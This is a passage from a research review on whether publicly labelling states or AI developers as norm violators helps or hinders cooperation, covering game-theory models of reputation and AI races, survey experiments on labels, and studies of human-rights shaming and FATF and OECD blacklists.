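Under consistent standing, as under stern judging, a good player who helps a bad partner loses its good name. The rules differ when two bad players meet. Each should refuse the other under stern judging, whereas under consistent standing a bad player can regain its good name by helping, even if its partner is also bad. Groups that follow consistent standing always recover from a single mistake, though they may take a long time. Even these groups rarely cooperated more than 65 per cent of the time.

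Penalties for dealing with a labelled developer therefore need not ruin cooperation, as long as the developer can regain good standing and most observers agree about who deserves the label. The second condition looks hard to meet. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* points out that the public version of these models assumes a central authority that rates everyone. Governments have never had one, and they did not agree on which states were rogues. But players in the private version never talk to one another, and Hilbe and colleagues cite experiments in which gossip brought people's opinions closer together. Real governments and companies are somewhere between the two versions, and an inspection report that all of them accepted would move them closer to the public version.

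*Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* reports that graded ratings can also sustain cooperation better than a plain good or bad, probably because one mistake then shifts a rating without reversing it. Towns and Rumelili likewise expected a scale to cause less trouble than a list of deviants, but because targets would resent it less.

### Apology

A target that really did break a norm has to convince others instead that it has changed. An apology alone doesn't prove this, because a target that plans to break the norm again can also apologise.

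Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, describes a model that she and O'Connor published in 2018. In each round of a repeated game, either of two players can exploit the other for a quick gain, though both do better if they keep cooperating. A player who has exploited the other can apologize. Cooperation can evolve despite insincere apologies, provided that apologizing either lowers the apologizer's payoff or is hard to fake. Rosenstock adds that these two conditions have much the same effect.

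Suppose, in another invented example, that a restored relationship is worth 3 a year to a developer. A developer that intends to comply expects it to last ten more years, for a total of 30. One that intends to cheat would gain 8 immediately and then lose the relationship. If apologising means giving up 10, only the first developer benefits from it, so a developer that apologises is probably sincere. If only two years remain, however, the sincere developer expects to gain only 6, so any sacrifice large enough to deter the cheat also deters the sincere developer.

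This is why the model applies only when the same parties keep dealing with each other. That condition may not hold for AI. A developer that expects somebody to win a decisive lead within two years has little reason to make sacrifices for a good relationship afterwards.

The model also depends on some players being willing to accept apologies from the start, despite the risk of being fooled. A label that describes the target as beyond reform removes that willingness, which was O'Sullivan's objection to "rogue". An exit route, meaning published conditions on which the labeller will withdraw the label, could work as an apology whose required sacrifice is set in advance. For an AI developer, a year of unrestricted outside testing would be expensive and hard to fake, unlike a new statement of principles.

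### Broken promises and refusals in an AI race

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a race between AI developers directly, whereas the models above were not built for AI companies. In each round, a developer works either safely or unsafely, and safe work is slower and costs more. The first to finish wins a large prize, but a winner that worked unsafely may suffer a disaster and lose everything.

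In a race where unsafe work is one and a half times as fast as safe work, two unsafe developers reach the prize sooner but keep it only if no disaster happens. When the chance of disaster is below about 33 per cent, both do better by being unsafe. Above about 78 per cent, each does better by being safe, even without outside pressure. Between these figures, both would be better off if both were safe, but each is tempted to be unsafe. The race needs governing only in this middle range.

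Han and colleagues first considered punishing all unsafe work by slowing down whoever does it. This can help when the risk is in the middle range. When the risk is low, effective punishment that burdens the punisher little also stops risk-taking that would have left both developers better off. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation. A regulator could avoid it by punishing only when the risk is in the middle range, but early in a technology's life nobody knows how large the risk is.

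Their alternative is to let two developers voluntarily promise each other, before the race, to work safely. The promise holds only if both agree to it. A developer that refuses and then works unsafely is "honest" and goes unpunished. One that promises and then works unsafely is "dishonest", and either its partner or an outside institution, such as the European Union, slows it down. Punishing also slows the partner, but not the institution, which is not in the race.

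At low risk, honest refusers came to dominate. In the lower part of the middle range of risk, the winners were developers that committed, kept their word and punished partners that did not. Unsafe work in the middle range was generally less common than with punishment alone, particularly when punishment was not very efficient. Institutional punishment gave similar results.

This is the best support in the models for labelling developers that break promises while leaving alone those that never made any. Some promise-breakers survived when punishment was inefficient, and Han and colleagues suggest that damaging their public reputation might be a remedy. On this view, a label helps enforce cooperation. But a scorecard that gave the same low mark for refusing a commitment and for breaking one would remove that distinction and give developers a reason to sign commitments they do not intend to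 honour.

Three assumptions weaken the case for leaving refusers alone. First, the model assumes that a disaster harms only the developer that caused it. If it also harmed the public, unsafe work would be acceptable over a much smaller range of risk, and perhaps over none. Second, committed developers in the main version work unsafely when a rival will not commit, so refusers do suffer for refusing. In real life, that would mean careful companies dropping their safety tests to keep up with a careless one. Third, partners and institutions always know who worked unsafely, so the model leaves out the false accusations that cause stern judging to fail.

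LaCroix and Mohseni (2021), in *The Tragedy of the AI Commons*, assume that everyone who agrees to cooperate does so, which leaves broken promises out of their model. An ethics agreement succeeds in the model if enough members of a group follow it; otherwise, everyone risks a loss. They conclude that cooperation is most promising when groups are small, members give up little by cooperating, and people think that failure would be dangerous.

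Their threshold also affects whether a label can end an agreement, though they do not discuss this. If an agreement among five developers needs only four of them, it can survive a label that drives one away, but if it needs all five, losing one ends it. Small groups may be better at cooperating, but each member is also harder to replace.

### Journalists as labellers

Da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?*, asked whether press coverage could keep AI products safe without government enforcement. They mention Google, which adjusted its AI search summaries in 2024 after one recommended glue as a pizza ingredient. The criticism in that case was about a particular fault that Google could fix, but in the model the press labels a whole developer as safe or unsafe.

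Developers in the model choose between making a safe product and a cheaper unsafe one, and users choose whether to adopt the product. In the central case, a user gains 0.4 from a safe product and loses 0.8 from an unsafe one. The engagement threshold is therefore two-thirds, meaning that users who trust blindly gain on average only if more than that share of developers are safe. Users can also follow the press. A careful outlet charges 0.1 and is right 90 per cent of the time, while a careless one is free and right half the time.

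Users and developers cooperated under a wide range of conditions, but not when reporting was too unreliable or too expensive, or when safety cost developers too much. Reliability matters because safe developers must gain enough extra sales to cover the cost of safety. Each sale earns a developer 0.4, and safety costs it 0.1. If every user follows an outlet that is right with probability q, a safe developer makes a sale with probability q and an unsafe one with probability 1 − q. Safety is then worthwhile only if 0.4 × (2q − 1) is more than 0.1, so the outlet must be right more than 62.5 per cent of the time. If safety costs 0.2, the threshold is 75 per cent, and it rises further if some users adopt everything without checking.

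Widespread safety also tends to undermine itself, because once most products are safe, users stop paying for careful reporting and trust everyone. Unsafe developers then move in, and careful reporting becomes worth paying for again. Da Fonseca and colleagues tried more than a million starting mixtures of strategies, and 38.6 per cent never reached this cycle, ending instead with every developer unsafe and no user adopting anything. In one pair of runs, a population that began with half its developers safe kept cycling, while one that began with 45 per cent safe collapsed. However, in simulations of smaller populations whose members occasionally tried a random strategy, cooperation recovered even from a start with no safe developers and no willing users.

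In this model, accurate labels make cooperation possible. But the cooperation is between a company and its customers, and a customer who avoids a bad product loses nothing by offending its maker. Governments that want a labelled developer to report its accidents are in a weaker position, because they need its cooperation. The careful outlet's mistakes in the model are also random, and da Fonseca and colleagues acknowledge that real outlets are often biased. A watchdog whose false labels fell mostly on foreign developers could do more harm than its overall accuracy suggested, especially if those developers already doubted its right to judge them.

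### Motives, pride and power

In these models, observers mislabel others only by honest mistake, but a real company might accuse a competitor to win its customers. Self-serving ratings would be less reliable than the models assume, and their errors would not average out.

The players in these models also have no pride. They want a good reputation only because it brings them help, so they always repair it when doing so is worth it to them. Cuba declined to rejoin the Organization of American States when it had the chance. Such a model could explain this only by assuming that membership was worth very little to Cuba, which may be partly true but leaves out what its leaders said about it.

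The models of indirect reciprocity also weight every onlooker's rating equally, whereas in Link and Phelan's account a label's effect depends on the labeller's power. A label from the American government could affect the estimate of p and the cost K for dozens of other countries at once.

The modellers chose their input values for convenience rather than measuring them. The results of 89.1 per cent for consistent standing and 38.6 per cent for collapse depend on those choices and are not forecasts. The modellers also assumed that people avoid partners with bad reputations, and the models do not show how much a real label lowers anyone's willingness to cooperate.

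## Survey experiments on labels and willingness to cooperate

Survey researchers can avoid the selection effect by assigning a label at random. In a typical experiment, two groups read the same news story, with the label in only one version, and then answer the same question. But most of these experiments are about terrorism, weapons or territory, and few ask directly about cooperation.

### An insult followed by a change of mind

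Ghosn and Bayram came closest to a direct test. In October and November 2018, they recruited 1,000 Americans through the polling firm YouGov. All participants read about attacks by the terrorist group Islamic State (ISIS), then a fictional news item in which the director of the CIA and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff said the United States needed Iran's help to defeat ISIS in Syria. They also read about an invented senator, John Ramsey, who had opposed working with Iran but changed his mind after a security briefing.

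The researchers varied Ramsey's party and how he had expressed his earlier opposition. In the plain version, he had said the United States should not cooperate with Iran under any circumstances. In the insulting version, he had said a "messianic apocalyptic cult" ran Iran and any agreement with it was like an agreement with the devil.

When Ramsey was a Republican, average support for working with Iran was 2.85 on a four-point scale without the insult and 2.45 with it. The predicted probability of strong support fell from 0.20 to 0.09, and the predicted probability of strong opposition rose from 0.07 to 0.16. Even so, 64 per cent of the whole sample supported cooperation. The paper's estimates imply that the Republican's insult reduced total support, strong or mild, from about 73 per cent to about 52 per cent. The insult thus made a popular policy contentious, and a similar drop from 60 per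 cent would have left it with minority support.

The result for a Democratic Ramsey is less certain. Ghosn and Bayram's main model compares every group with the people who read about a Republican who had not used the insult, so for the Democrat it mixes the effect of the insult with the effect of his party. Between the two Democratic versions, total support falls from about 69 per cent without the insult to 62 per cent with it. A rough calculation from the published standard errors suggests that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 7 times in 100, which narrowly misses the usual threshold of 5 in 100. The effect is somewhat larger when the model includes control variables, but the researchers measured those after respondents had read the story, and the insult could have changed one of them, feelings towards Iran.

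Even the plain version of Ramsey had ruled out all cooperation, so the experiment measures what an insult adds to firm opposition, not what a label adds when the politician has said nothing before. The insult also alleged that Iran was determined to "take over and destroy" the Middle East, a much stronger claim than that Iran had broken an agreement. On the other hand, Americans had heard hostile language about Iran for decades, and Ghosn and Bayram acknowledge that one more remark could only remind them of it. The full effect of those decades could be much larger than the effect of one sentence.

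Ghosn and Bayram offer three explanations for the drop. People who see a state as an enemy notice the facts that fit that image and overlook the rest. They mistrust the enemy's motives, so they attribute its good behaviour to circumstances. They also like to think of their own side as the enemy's opposite, which makes working with the enemy feel immoral. The experiment does not separate these explanations. A fourth possibility is that the insult damaged Ramsey's reputation instead of Iran's. A voter who thought him reckless could ignore his new advice without thinking worse of Iran.

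How to restore willingness to cooperate depends on why the label reduced it. Inspections could reassure people who doubt that Iran will comply, but they would do little for people who think any deal with Iran is immoral.

### Hawks who make peace

Ghosn and Bayram found that the insult did more damage when it came from the Republican. This differs from what political scientists have usually found, which is that hawks, politicians known for favouring military strength, can persuade their own voters to accept a peace deal more easily than doves can. Voters reason that if even a hawk recommends the deal, it must be safe, so a Republican who comes round to working with Iran should be especially persuasive.

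The two findings are compatible, since a tough reputation might help a politician make peace even if a history of insults hurts him. Without the insult, the Republican did slightly better than the Democrat, although the difference could easily be due to chance. A hawk's support for a deal is reassuring because voters think he judges adversaries strictly but on the evidence. If he has compared the adversary to the devil, voters have a harder time seeing what evidence could have changed his mind, and they may suspect some other motive.

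A hawkish leader also has to convince the other country that he wants peace. In a 2021 survey experiment, Americans read about a fictional Russian president who closed one of Russia's seven military bases in the Arctic, where the United States was the stronger power. About 30 per cent wanted to close American bases in return when the president had a reputation for favouring military solutions, compared with about 46 per cent when he had a reputation for diplomacy. Respondents were also 31 percentage points more likely to believe that the president wanted peace if he was known for diplomacy.

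When the Russian president closed five bases instead of one, respondents became more willing to reciprocate, but the hawk still trailed the dove by 12 points, a gap not reliably smaller than the earlier 16 points. In the model of apology that Rosenstock describes, a large enough sacrifice should show that the party making it is sincere, but these respondents still held the hawk's past against him after he had closed most of his bases.

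Reputation made almost no difference when Russia was the stronger power in the Arctic and closed only one base. Fewer than one in five respondents wanted to reciprocate, whether the president was a hawk or a dove. This fits the engagement threshold, because a bad reputation cannot block a deal that people would refuse anyway.

### Labels that change feelings more than policies

In *Is Terrorism Necessarily Violent?*, Ben Sasson-Gordis and Yakter tested the word "terrorism" on 2,005 Israeli Jews in May 2022. Each respondent read that Israeli leaders had condemned one of four Palestinian actions: attempts to kill Israelis, a campaign for an economic boycott, petitions to the international court in The Hague, or illegal building in the West Bank. Some read a plain description, and others read the same description with a label such as "economic terrorism" or "legal terrorism".

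For the three non-violent actions, the label raised agreement that the action was terrorism by about 0.4 points on a ten-point scale. It raised agreement that Israel would be justified in using force by only about 0.2 points, which could be due to chance, and it hardly affected whether people thought the action legitimate. The action itself mattered far more than the label. Support for force was about 1.7 points higher when the Palestinians had tried to kill people than when they had done something non-violent.

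Within those averages, the results differed by political camp. Among centrists, the share who strongly endorsed force rose from 38 to 53 per cent when the action carried the label. It rose only from 16 to 20 per cent on the left and stayed at about 73 per cent on the right. The difference between centrists and the others is statistically uncertain but plausible, because people on the right already favoured force, people on the left mostly rejected it, and centrists had more room to change their minds.

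Ben Sasson-Gordis and Yakter repeated the experiment with 1,135 American volunteers, who read about Iran. The label made liberals about 0.9 points more willing to call a boycott, a lawsuit or sanctions evasion terrorism but barely changed their support for force, and the same was true of conservatives. Again, support for force shifted most among people who were neither liberal nor conservative, a small group. Neither experiment asked about cooperation, and a person who opposes military action against Iran may also oppose a treaty with it.

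The word "socialist" has an even weaker effect on policy, although Americans feel strongly about it. In *Viewed from Different Engels?*, Ozer et al. (2022) asked 800 Americans which countries came to mind as socialist. People who disliked socialism tended to name American adversaries such as Russia, China and North Korea, and people who liked it named those countries much less often. The two groups thus associated the word with different stereotypes, so on Link and Phelan's account it should affect them differently.

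Ozer et al. then told some respondents that social security, welfare and free college were popular in socialist countries, and told the others that these policies were popular in capitalist countries. Support was almost identical in the two groups, even among people who disliked socialism. In a second study, 530 people read an invented article that blamed the failings of the American government's Covid-19 relief package on either socialism or capitalism. Among those who liked socialism, about 18 per cent thought the criticism fair when it blamed socialism, and 82 per cent when it blamed capitalism. These respondents strongly defended socialism, but the label still did not reduce support for the policy.

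This is only indirect evidence about norm-violator labels, because these researchers labelled policies instead of partners. Americans also have decades of experience with social security, so they hardly need a label to form an opinion of it. Few people know what an agreement on testing AI models would involve, so a label could influence public opinion of it more.

Messages about a nuclear agreement with Iran had a somewhat larger effect. In January 2022, YouGov asked 1,000 Americans for their opinion of the 2015 deal, showed them arguments for and against it, and asked again. Support fell by about 7 percentage points on average, whether the arguments concerned the deal's terms, America's allies, American security or trust. People who already opposed the deal were the least likely to change their minds, though arguments about trust won over about one in ten of them, possibly because the case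 for the deal included international inspections. The fall suggests that a politician who defends a deal with an adversary could lose support even when the public hears both sides.

### Offers from a rival

People can also reject a proposal just because a rival made it, which psychologists call reactive devaluation. Ghosn and Bayram describe an experiment, published by Stillinger and colleagues in 1990, in which Americans were more likely to endorse a disarmament plan, and to think it good for the United States, if they believed it came from President Reagan rather than the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev. Maoz and colleagues also found in 2002 that Israelis and Palestinians each rated a peace plan lower if the other side appeared to have written it.

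Neither experiment used a label. Participants thought less of a proposal simply because it came from a rival, so dropping a label would not necessarily make a rival's offers welcome. This reactive devaluation, which also affects Americans, is another reason to have a neutral body propose an AI testing standard, in addition to the resentment of the West that Zarakol describes.

Herrmann and Shannon (2001), cited by Ghosn and Bayram, found that the public reacted more harshly when an enemy broke an international norm than when an ally did. People may therefore accept a label more readily when it is applied to a country they already dislike. That would help a government mobilise its voters, but make the label less informative, because the same conduct by an ally would attract less blame.

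### Accusations in front of third parties

Governments often accuse a rival to try to persuade other countries. Kohama, Inamasu and Tago (2017), in *To Denounce, or Not To Denounce*, tested whether this works on the public of a third country. In November 2014 they told 2,059 people in Japan about two unnamed countries whose fighter jets had nearly collided in airspace that both claimed. Each government either refused to comment, justified its own flight as routine and legitimate, or denounced the other's action as "extremely dangerous and abnormal". Respondents then said how much they supported each country.

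The table gives a country's average support, from 1 for full opposition to 4 for full support.

| The country's own statement | Opponent gives no comment | Opponent justifies itself | Opponent denounces |
|---|---|---|---|
| No comment | 1.56 | 1.60 | 1.47 |
| Justifies itself | 2.57 | 2.11 | 1.80 |
| Denounces | 3.05 | 2.89 | 2.10 |

A country gained the most support by denouncing its opponent, whatever the opponent did. When the opponent was silent, 76 per cent of respondents supported a country that denounced it, compared with 62 per cent for one that justified itself and 12 per cent for one that also said nothing. Adler-Nissen warned that stigmatising can harm the accuser, but Kohama and colleagues found little sign of this, perhaps because their respondents knew nothing else about the incident. By contrast, European governments that resisted the American "rogue" label knew a good deal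 about Iran and Cuba and had trade to protect.

Denunciation also reduced support for the country it targeted, unless that country had stayed silent. Support for the silent country was already so low that an accusation barely reduced it further. Respondents also suspected the silent country of hiding something, especially when its opponent had denounced it. An AI company that declines to comment on an accusation might give the same impression, although this experiment did not test reactions to companies.

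Kohama and colleagues compare the two governments' situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, although both would be better off if neither did. Their figures support only the first part of this comparison. Denouncing was always the better choice for each country individually, but two countries that denounced each other were about as popular as two that justified themselves, and more popular than two that stayed silent. About 40 per cent of respondents answered "don't know" when both governments made the same kind of accusation or justification, compared with 18 per cent when the statements differed. Mutual accusation would probably do more harm to the two governments' relations with each other, which the experiment did not measure.

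In June 2015 the researchers repeated the experiment with about 2,000 people in each of the United States and South Korea, this time naming the countries as China and Japan. Denouncing a silent opponent again increased support for the accuser. Self-justification worked only for the country that respondents already preferred, which was Japan in the United States and China in South Korea. If this applies to AI, an accused government's explanation will mainly persuade people who already favour that government.

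These accusations concerned a single flight, not the character of the country responsible, so strictly speaking the experiment tested the condemnation of an act rather than a norm-violator label. It also measured support for a country, and someone may side with Japan in a dispute while still wanting their own government to trade or negotiate with China.

### The accused country's own citizens

None of these experiments tested how citizens respond when another country labels their own government a norm violator. Such criticism could provoke a nationalist backlash, in which people rally behind a government they might otherwise criticise. The government would then have less reason to comply, and officials who favour compliance would risk appearing to serve foreign interests. If citizens already distrust their government, the criticism may instead confirm their suspicions.

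The results from third countries show that a government has a reason to answer a denunciation with one of its own even without pressure from home. In the Japanese experiment, a country that had just been denounced raised its average support from 1.80 to 2.10 by replying with a denunciation instead of a justification. Counter-accusations like those Cuba and Libya made against Reagan may therefore be aimed partly at foreign audiences, so they are not good evidence that people at home feel insulted.

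The experiments on reactive devaluation are more relevant to how the target's public reacts, since Maoz and colleagues questioned both Israelis and Palestinians. Each public was wary of the other's plan, so a labeller cannot assume that only its own voters would oppose an agreement. But suspicion of a foreign peace plan differs from anger at a foreign accusation, and a country's citizens could resent the accusation and still want the agreement.

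### AI agreements with China

*AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, a January 2019 report, describes an early experiment on AI. Americans read randomly assigned messages about an AI arms race with China, then rated how much they agreed that the United States should invest more in military AI and that it should work to cooperate with China. Most groups agreed about equally with both statements. The messages generally had little effect, though one lowered agreement with more military investment by 27 per cent.

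More recent surveys also suggest that people can want both competition and cooperation. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) found that Americans considered their country's dominance in AI very important and viewed Chinese dominance very unfavourably. Yet they most favoured AI governance by multinational bodies and by partnerships between governments and companies. A respondent who wants the United States to stay ahead may still want someone else to check what the leading companies are doing.

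Li (2026), in *Public Trust in Global AI Governance*, found that geopolitical rivalry influences whom people trust to govern AI. People who thought AI was good for society and supported international cooperation placed more trust in a broad range of actors, including rivals. Li suggests that emphasising shared benefits might narrow the gaps in trust. However, this is a correlation, and people already inclined to cooperate may be more trusting in general, in which case a new message would do little to increase trust among others.

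None of these three works tests the effect of calling China a violator of an AI safety norm. Any estimate for AI therefore has to come from the experiments on other subjects, which suggest a modest drop in support, concentrated among people with no settled view. Many people may have no settled view on AI agreements. These agreements also lack the long history of hostility between Americans and Iran that preceded Senator Ramsey's insult, although many Americans already distrust China for other reasons.

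Researchers could easily test this directly by describing the same AI testing agreement with China to everyone, while telling one group that China had broken an earlier commitment and another that China was a "rogue" AI power. Comparing the groups would separate the effect of a label from the effect of a finding about one act. Telling half of each group that inspectors could check the results would also show whether verification makes up for the label, as it does in the engagement calculation.

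### From survey respondents to governments

Respondents in these experiments read a few sentences and answer within minutes, and nothing happens to them if they are wrong. A real label may have a larger effect because people hear it for years, or a smaller one because they also hear replies to it. Most of the respondents were American, and the vignettes rarely gave details of a deal. Ghosn and Bayram, for instance, did not say what cooperating with Iran would involve.

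Ghosn and Bayram expect leaders to be less susceptible to labels than the public, because leaders have secret intelligence and can judge an adversary in more detail. They also cite a counterexample in President George H. W. Bush, who did not change his view of Gorbachev until the Berlin Wall fell. The political scientist Joshua Kertzer reviewed earlier experiments and found that leaders and ordinary citizens respond to the same information in much the same way. This finding makes survey results more relevant to governments, but leaders in such experiments are not making real decisions and do not have advisers and intelligence reports to consult.

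Public opinion can also constrain a leader who is not personally affected by a label, but how much depends on whether voters notice the agreement and care enough to punish anyone for it. Even a 20-point fall in support need not be decisive. The fall in the Iran experiment left a majority in favour, and Reagan signed a missile treaty with the country he had called an "evil empire". A treaty that needs legislative approval is much more exposed to this pressure than a technical channel through which two governments exchange reports of AI accidents. Most voters would never hear of the channel, so their opinion of the other country would matter less than that of the officials who run it.

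## Statistical studies of public criticism and official blacklists

It is harder for a government to change its conduct than for a survey respondent to change their mind, because the government may have to pass a law or risk losing power. Several researchers have therefore studied what governments did after campaigners, other governments or official bodies criticised them. Nobody assigns this criticism at random, so the selection effect also applies to these studies. They cover human rights, money laundering, tax and human trafficking, but not AI.

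### Abuses after public criticism

Hafner-Burton (2008), in *Sticks and Stones*, compared 145 countries from 1975 to 2000. She scored each country from 0 to 3 every year by how many of three sources had criticised its human rights record: Amnesty International, the Western news magazines Newsweek and The Economist, and the UN Commission on Human Rights. Her two outcomes, measured a year after the criticism, were political terror (killings, torture, disappearances and political imprisonment), on a scale from 0 to 8, and abuse of political rights (such as unfair elections), on a scale from 0 to 6.

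Terror did not fall after criticism, and some kinds of abuse rose. Each additional source of criticism was associated with a rise in torture of about 0.05 points on a scale from 0 to 2, which is small but unlikely to be due to chance. More criticism from Amnesty alone also preceded more terror overall, though the estimates imply a gap of only about 0.1 points on the 0–8 scale between the most and least criticised countries. Political rights tended to improve, most clearly after three years, when each additional source was associated with a fall of 0.07 points in abuses of those rights.

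Hafner-Burton suggests that a president can call an election or change a law more easily than he can control what officers do in police cells. Some rulers also use violence to offset reforms that foreigners pressed on them, for example by holding an election and then beating opposition supporters. During Zimbabwe's 2008 election, President Mugabe's men beat and tortured the opposition leader and persecuted his supporters until the opposition leader withdrew.

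The selection effect could explain some of these results, because violent governments attract criticism and tend to stay violent. Hafner-Burton's comparison adjusts for each country's terror in the previous three years, and for its wealth, wars and form of government. The most violent governments also did not always attract the most criticism. Of the eleven countries with the worst terror scores in 2000, only China, Russia and Sierra Leone were among the ten that Amnesty criticised most, a list that included the United Kingdom and the United States. Hafner-Burton also used characteristics that she assumed did not affect abuses directly, such as the size of a country's armed forces, to predict how much criticism it would receive. The estimated effect of criticism on terror then became too imprecise to distinguish from zero, though she warned that this check was weak.

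The study's main terror scores are based on the US State Department's annual reports, so criticism that exposes hidden torture could raise a country's score even if its police tortured no more people than before. The study is therefore better evidence that criticism often fails to stop violence than that criticism increases it.

Other studies are more encouraging. *Shame on You* (Franklin, 2008) examined 873 protests and other challenges to governments in seven Latin American countries between 1981 and 1995, and found that governments repressed later challenges less after criticism of their human rights record. OpenGlobalRights' *Shaming and blaming* describes research on more than 400 activities that human rights organisations aimed at governments. The research also took account of the presence of local rights groups and pressure from other outsiders. Local groups can keep up the pressure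 after foreign newspapers stop covering the issue, so the effects of the same criticism could differ between countries.

### Criticism from friends and rivals

Critics also differ in ways these averages don't show. Since 2008, UN members have reviewed one another's human rights records in turn through the Universal Periodic Review. The government under review must say publicly which of the other governments' recommendations it accepts. *The relational politics of shame* (Terman and Voeten, 2017) analysed 41,066 recommendations from the first twenty sessions. Governments accepted 96 per cent of the mildest recommendations, which praised them or asked for very little, but only 56 per cent of those that demanded a change in behaviour.

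Governments criticised their friends less harshly and were more likely to accept criticism from them. Terman and Voeten measured friendship partly by how similarly two countries voted in the UN General Assembly. When the critic was one standard deviation closer to the target on this measure, the target was 6 percentage points more likely to accept a recommendation on the same kind of issue and of similar severity. For the most demanding recommendations, the difference was 8 points. Governments were also about 5 points more likely to accept a recommendation from a country that sold them weapons. The results for military allies and aid donors were less consistent.

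Terman and Voeten explain this by arguing that a government can dismiss a rival's criticism as an attempt to damage its reputation, but a friend has little reason to criticise unless it cares about the issue. The target therefore has to consider whether refusing will harm the friendship.

Friendship has a modest effect compared with how demanding a recommendation is. Targets were 28 percentage points less likely to accept the most demanding recommendations than the mildest. Some of the friendship effect may also come from gentler wording, which a three-level scale of severity could easily miss. Governments also do not always carry out the recommendations they accept. The monitoring group UPR Info calculated that after two and a half years governments had at least partly carried out 48 per cent of the recommendations they had accepted and 19 per cent of the others. Even if acceptance caused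 that whole difference, raising acceptance by 6 points would lead governments to carry out fewer than two more recommendations in every hundred.

Terman's 2023 book, *The Geopolitics of Shaming*, extends the argument. As UChicago News' *When does shaming work?* summarises it, leaders can easily condemn a rival and may gain politically from it, but condemning an ally risks a valuable relationship. Shaming is therefore most common where it is least likely to help. In an essay for Public Seminar, Terman gives the example of Senator Ted Cruz, who proposed in 2014 to rename the street outside the Chinese embassy in Washington after the dissident Liu Xiaobo. Some people in China suggested renaming the American embassy's street in Beijing after Edward Snowden, who had leaked American intelligence secrets. According to Cronin-Furman's *Beyond the Backlash* (2025), the book's core contention is that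 shaming may have little to do with improving human rights in the target country.

If Terman is right, Hafner-Burton's averages mostly reflect criticism that had little chance of working, and criticism from an ally could do better. But allies criticise less often, and the recommendations in the UN reviews asked for changes in particular practices. Nobody has shown that a government would accept being called a norm violator by an ally as readily as it accepts an ally's recommendation of that kind.

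### How a country gets on and off the money-laundering list

Official blacklists are closer to labels because they publicly name whole countries as deficient. The best-studied blacklist comes from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries created in 1989 to set standards against money laundering. Its members at first rejected a blacklist and reviewed one another instead. They published their first list in 2000 and named 23 countries and territories within two years.

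FATF has revised the procedure several times. Since 2010 it has worked roughly as follows:

1. FATF sets standards, known as the 40 Recommendations, which most countries have promised to meet.
2. About once every ten years, a team of experts reviews a country's laws and visits it, using a handbook of nearly 200 pages.
3. The country comments on the draft report, and FATF's members discuss it and decide whether the weaknesses are serious enough for a listing.
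4. A country that makes a high-level political commitment to fix them goes on the "grey list", with an agreed plan and deadlines. Countries with the most serious weaknesses go on the "blacklist", and FATF asks other governments to make their banks take extra care with them or, in the case of Iran and North Korea, to restrict business with them.
5. When a grey-listed country has completed its plan, FATF sends a team to check, and its members then decide whether to remove it.

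FATF added South Africa and Nigeria to its grey list in February 2023, according to Politicsweb's *Outcomes FATF Plenary, 22-24 February 2023* (2023). It removed both in October 2025. The average listing has lasted about four years.

Listing by FATF does not end cooperation with the listed country. A grey-listed country has to send progress reports and admit FATF inspectors, so it probably deals with FATF more than before. However, the procedure is less neutral than the handbook suggests. *Do Things Fall Apart?* (2024) argues that implicit biases undermine the procedure's credibility and that the listings fall disproportionately on developing countries.

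### Whether banks punish listed countries

FATF cannot fine anyone, but Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, argues that banks and investors enforce its standards. They treat a listed country as riskier, so payments to and from it become slower and more expensive. Local banks and firms then press their government to pass the laws FATF wants. Morse found that listed countries became more likely to criminalize terrorist financing. *The Bankers' Blacklist* (Morse, 2022) describes how industry groups and officials in the Philippines and Thailand pushed for reform because they feared the lists.

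Using quarterly data from 2010 to 2015, Morse also found that listing was associated with a fall of about 14 per cent in cross-border lending between banks. This would be a severe penalty, larger than the median fall of about 10 per cent in the recession of 2007 to 2009.

Case-Ruchala and Nance (2021), in *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do*, doubted that banks react this way and later published a fuller test. Missing economic data had reduced Morse's sample to ten countries. When they included all 47 listed countries and 88 that FATF had never listed, the fall in lending shrank to less than 3 per cent and could have been due to chance. They then extended the data to 2020 and used a newer method designed for countries that join a list at different times. They found no clear effect on bank lending, portfolio investment, foreign direct investment or World Bank aid.

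Their interviews with people who help banks vet customers suggest why. Banks check customers against dozens or hundreds of lists, which often disagree, and they buy detailed information about individual customers from specialist firms. Listing a whole country adds little to this information. One standard questionnaire, written by a group of large global banks, has 107 questions and never mentions FATF's lists.

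Case-Ruchala and Nance conclude that governments reform because they believe a listing will hurt their economies, whether or not it does. One official told the political scientist Jason Sharman that the prospect concentrated policymakers' minds like "a gun to the head". If they are right, fear of economic harm can drive reform for years even if listings do little harm.

The newer results are weaker evidence against Morse than they may seem. The newer method gives a plausible range for the effect on bank lending from a fall of about 35 per cent to a rise of about 26 per cent, which easily includes her estimate. The simpler comparison of all 135 countries excludes a fall as large as hers, but it uses the older method, which can mislead when countries are listed at different times. Both methods also leave one form of selection in place, because governments with the most to lose may reform before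 FATF lists them. The listed countries may therefore be those that banks would punish least.

A change in FATF's practice offers some evidence about exit routes. From February 2016, it added to its grey list only countries that had committed to a plan and a timetable, and it described them more positively. *Economic impact of FATF Greylisting* (2024), a study from La Trobe University in Australia, found that listing was associated with worse economic results mainly between 2008 and 2015. After the change, some indicators improved with listing, including the value of listed countries' stock markets. Investors may have come to see a grey listing as a sign of reform. But a government willing to commit to a plan might have improved anyway, so the study cannot show that the exit route caused the better results.

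### Tax havens and trafficking grades

In June 2000 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, named 35 jurisdictions as tax havens, many of them small islands. This list had far less enforcement behind it, as the OECD threatened joint sanctions but never imposed them. Sharman argued in 2009 that a blacklist can do damage even without sanctions, because it gives the listed places a reputation as bad actors, which may lead investors to avoid them. In his view, this makes stigma and economic pressure hard to separate.

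By 2002 all but seven of the listed havens had promised to be more open and to exchange tax information, and the last three came off the list in 2009. The OECD had made these promises easier to give by lowering its demands after the United States withdrew support for part of the project in 2001. Many havens also made their promises conditional on equal treatment for OECD members such as Switzerland and Luxembourg, which had not joined the scheme. They accepted a norm of openness but pointed out that the labellers did not follow it, a mild form of what Adler-Nissen calls counter-stigmatisation.

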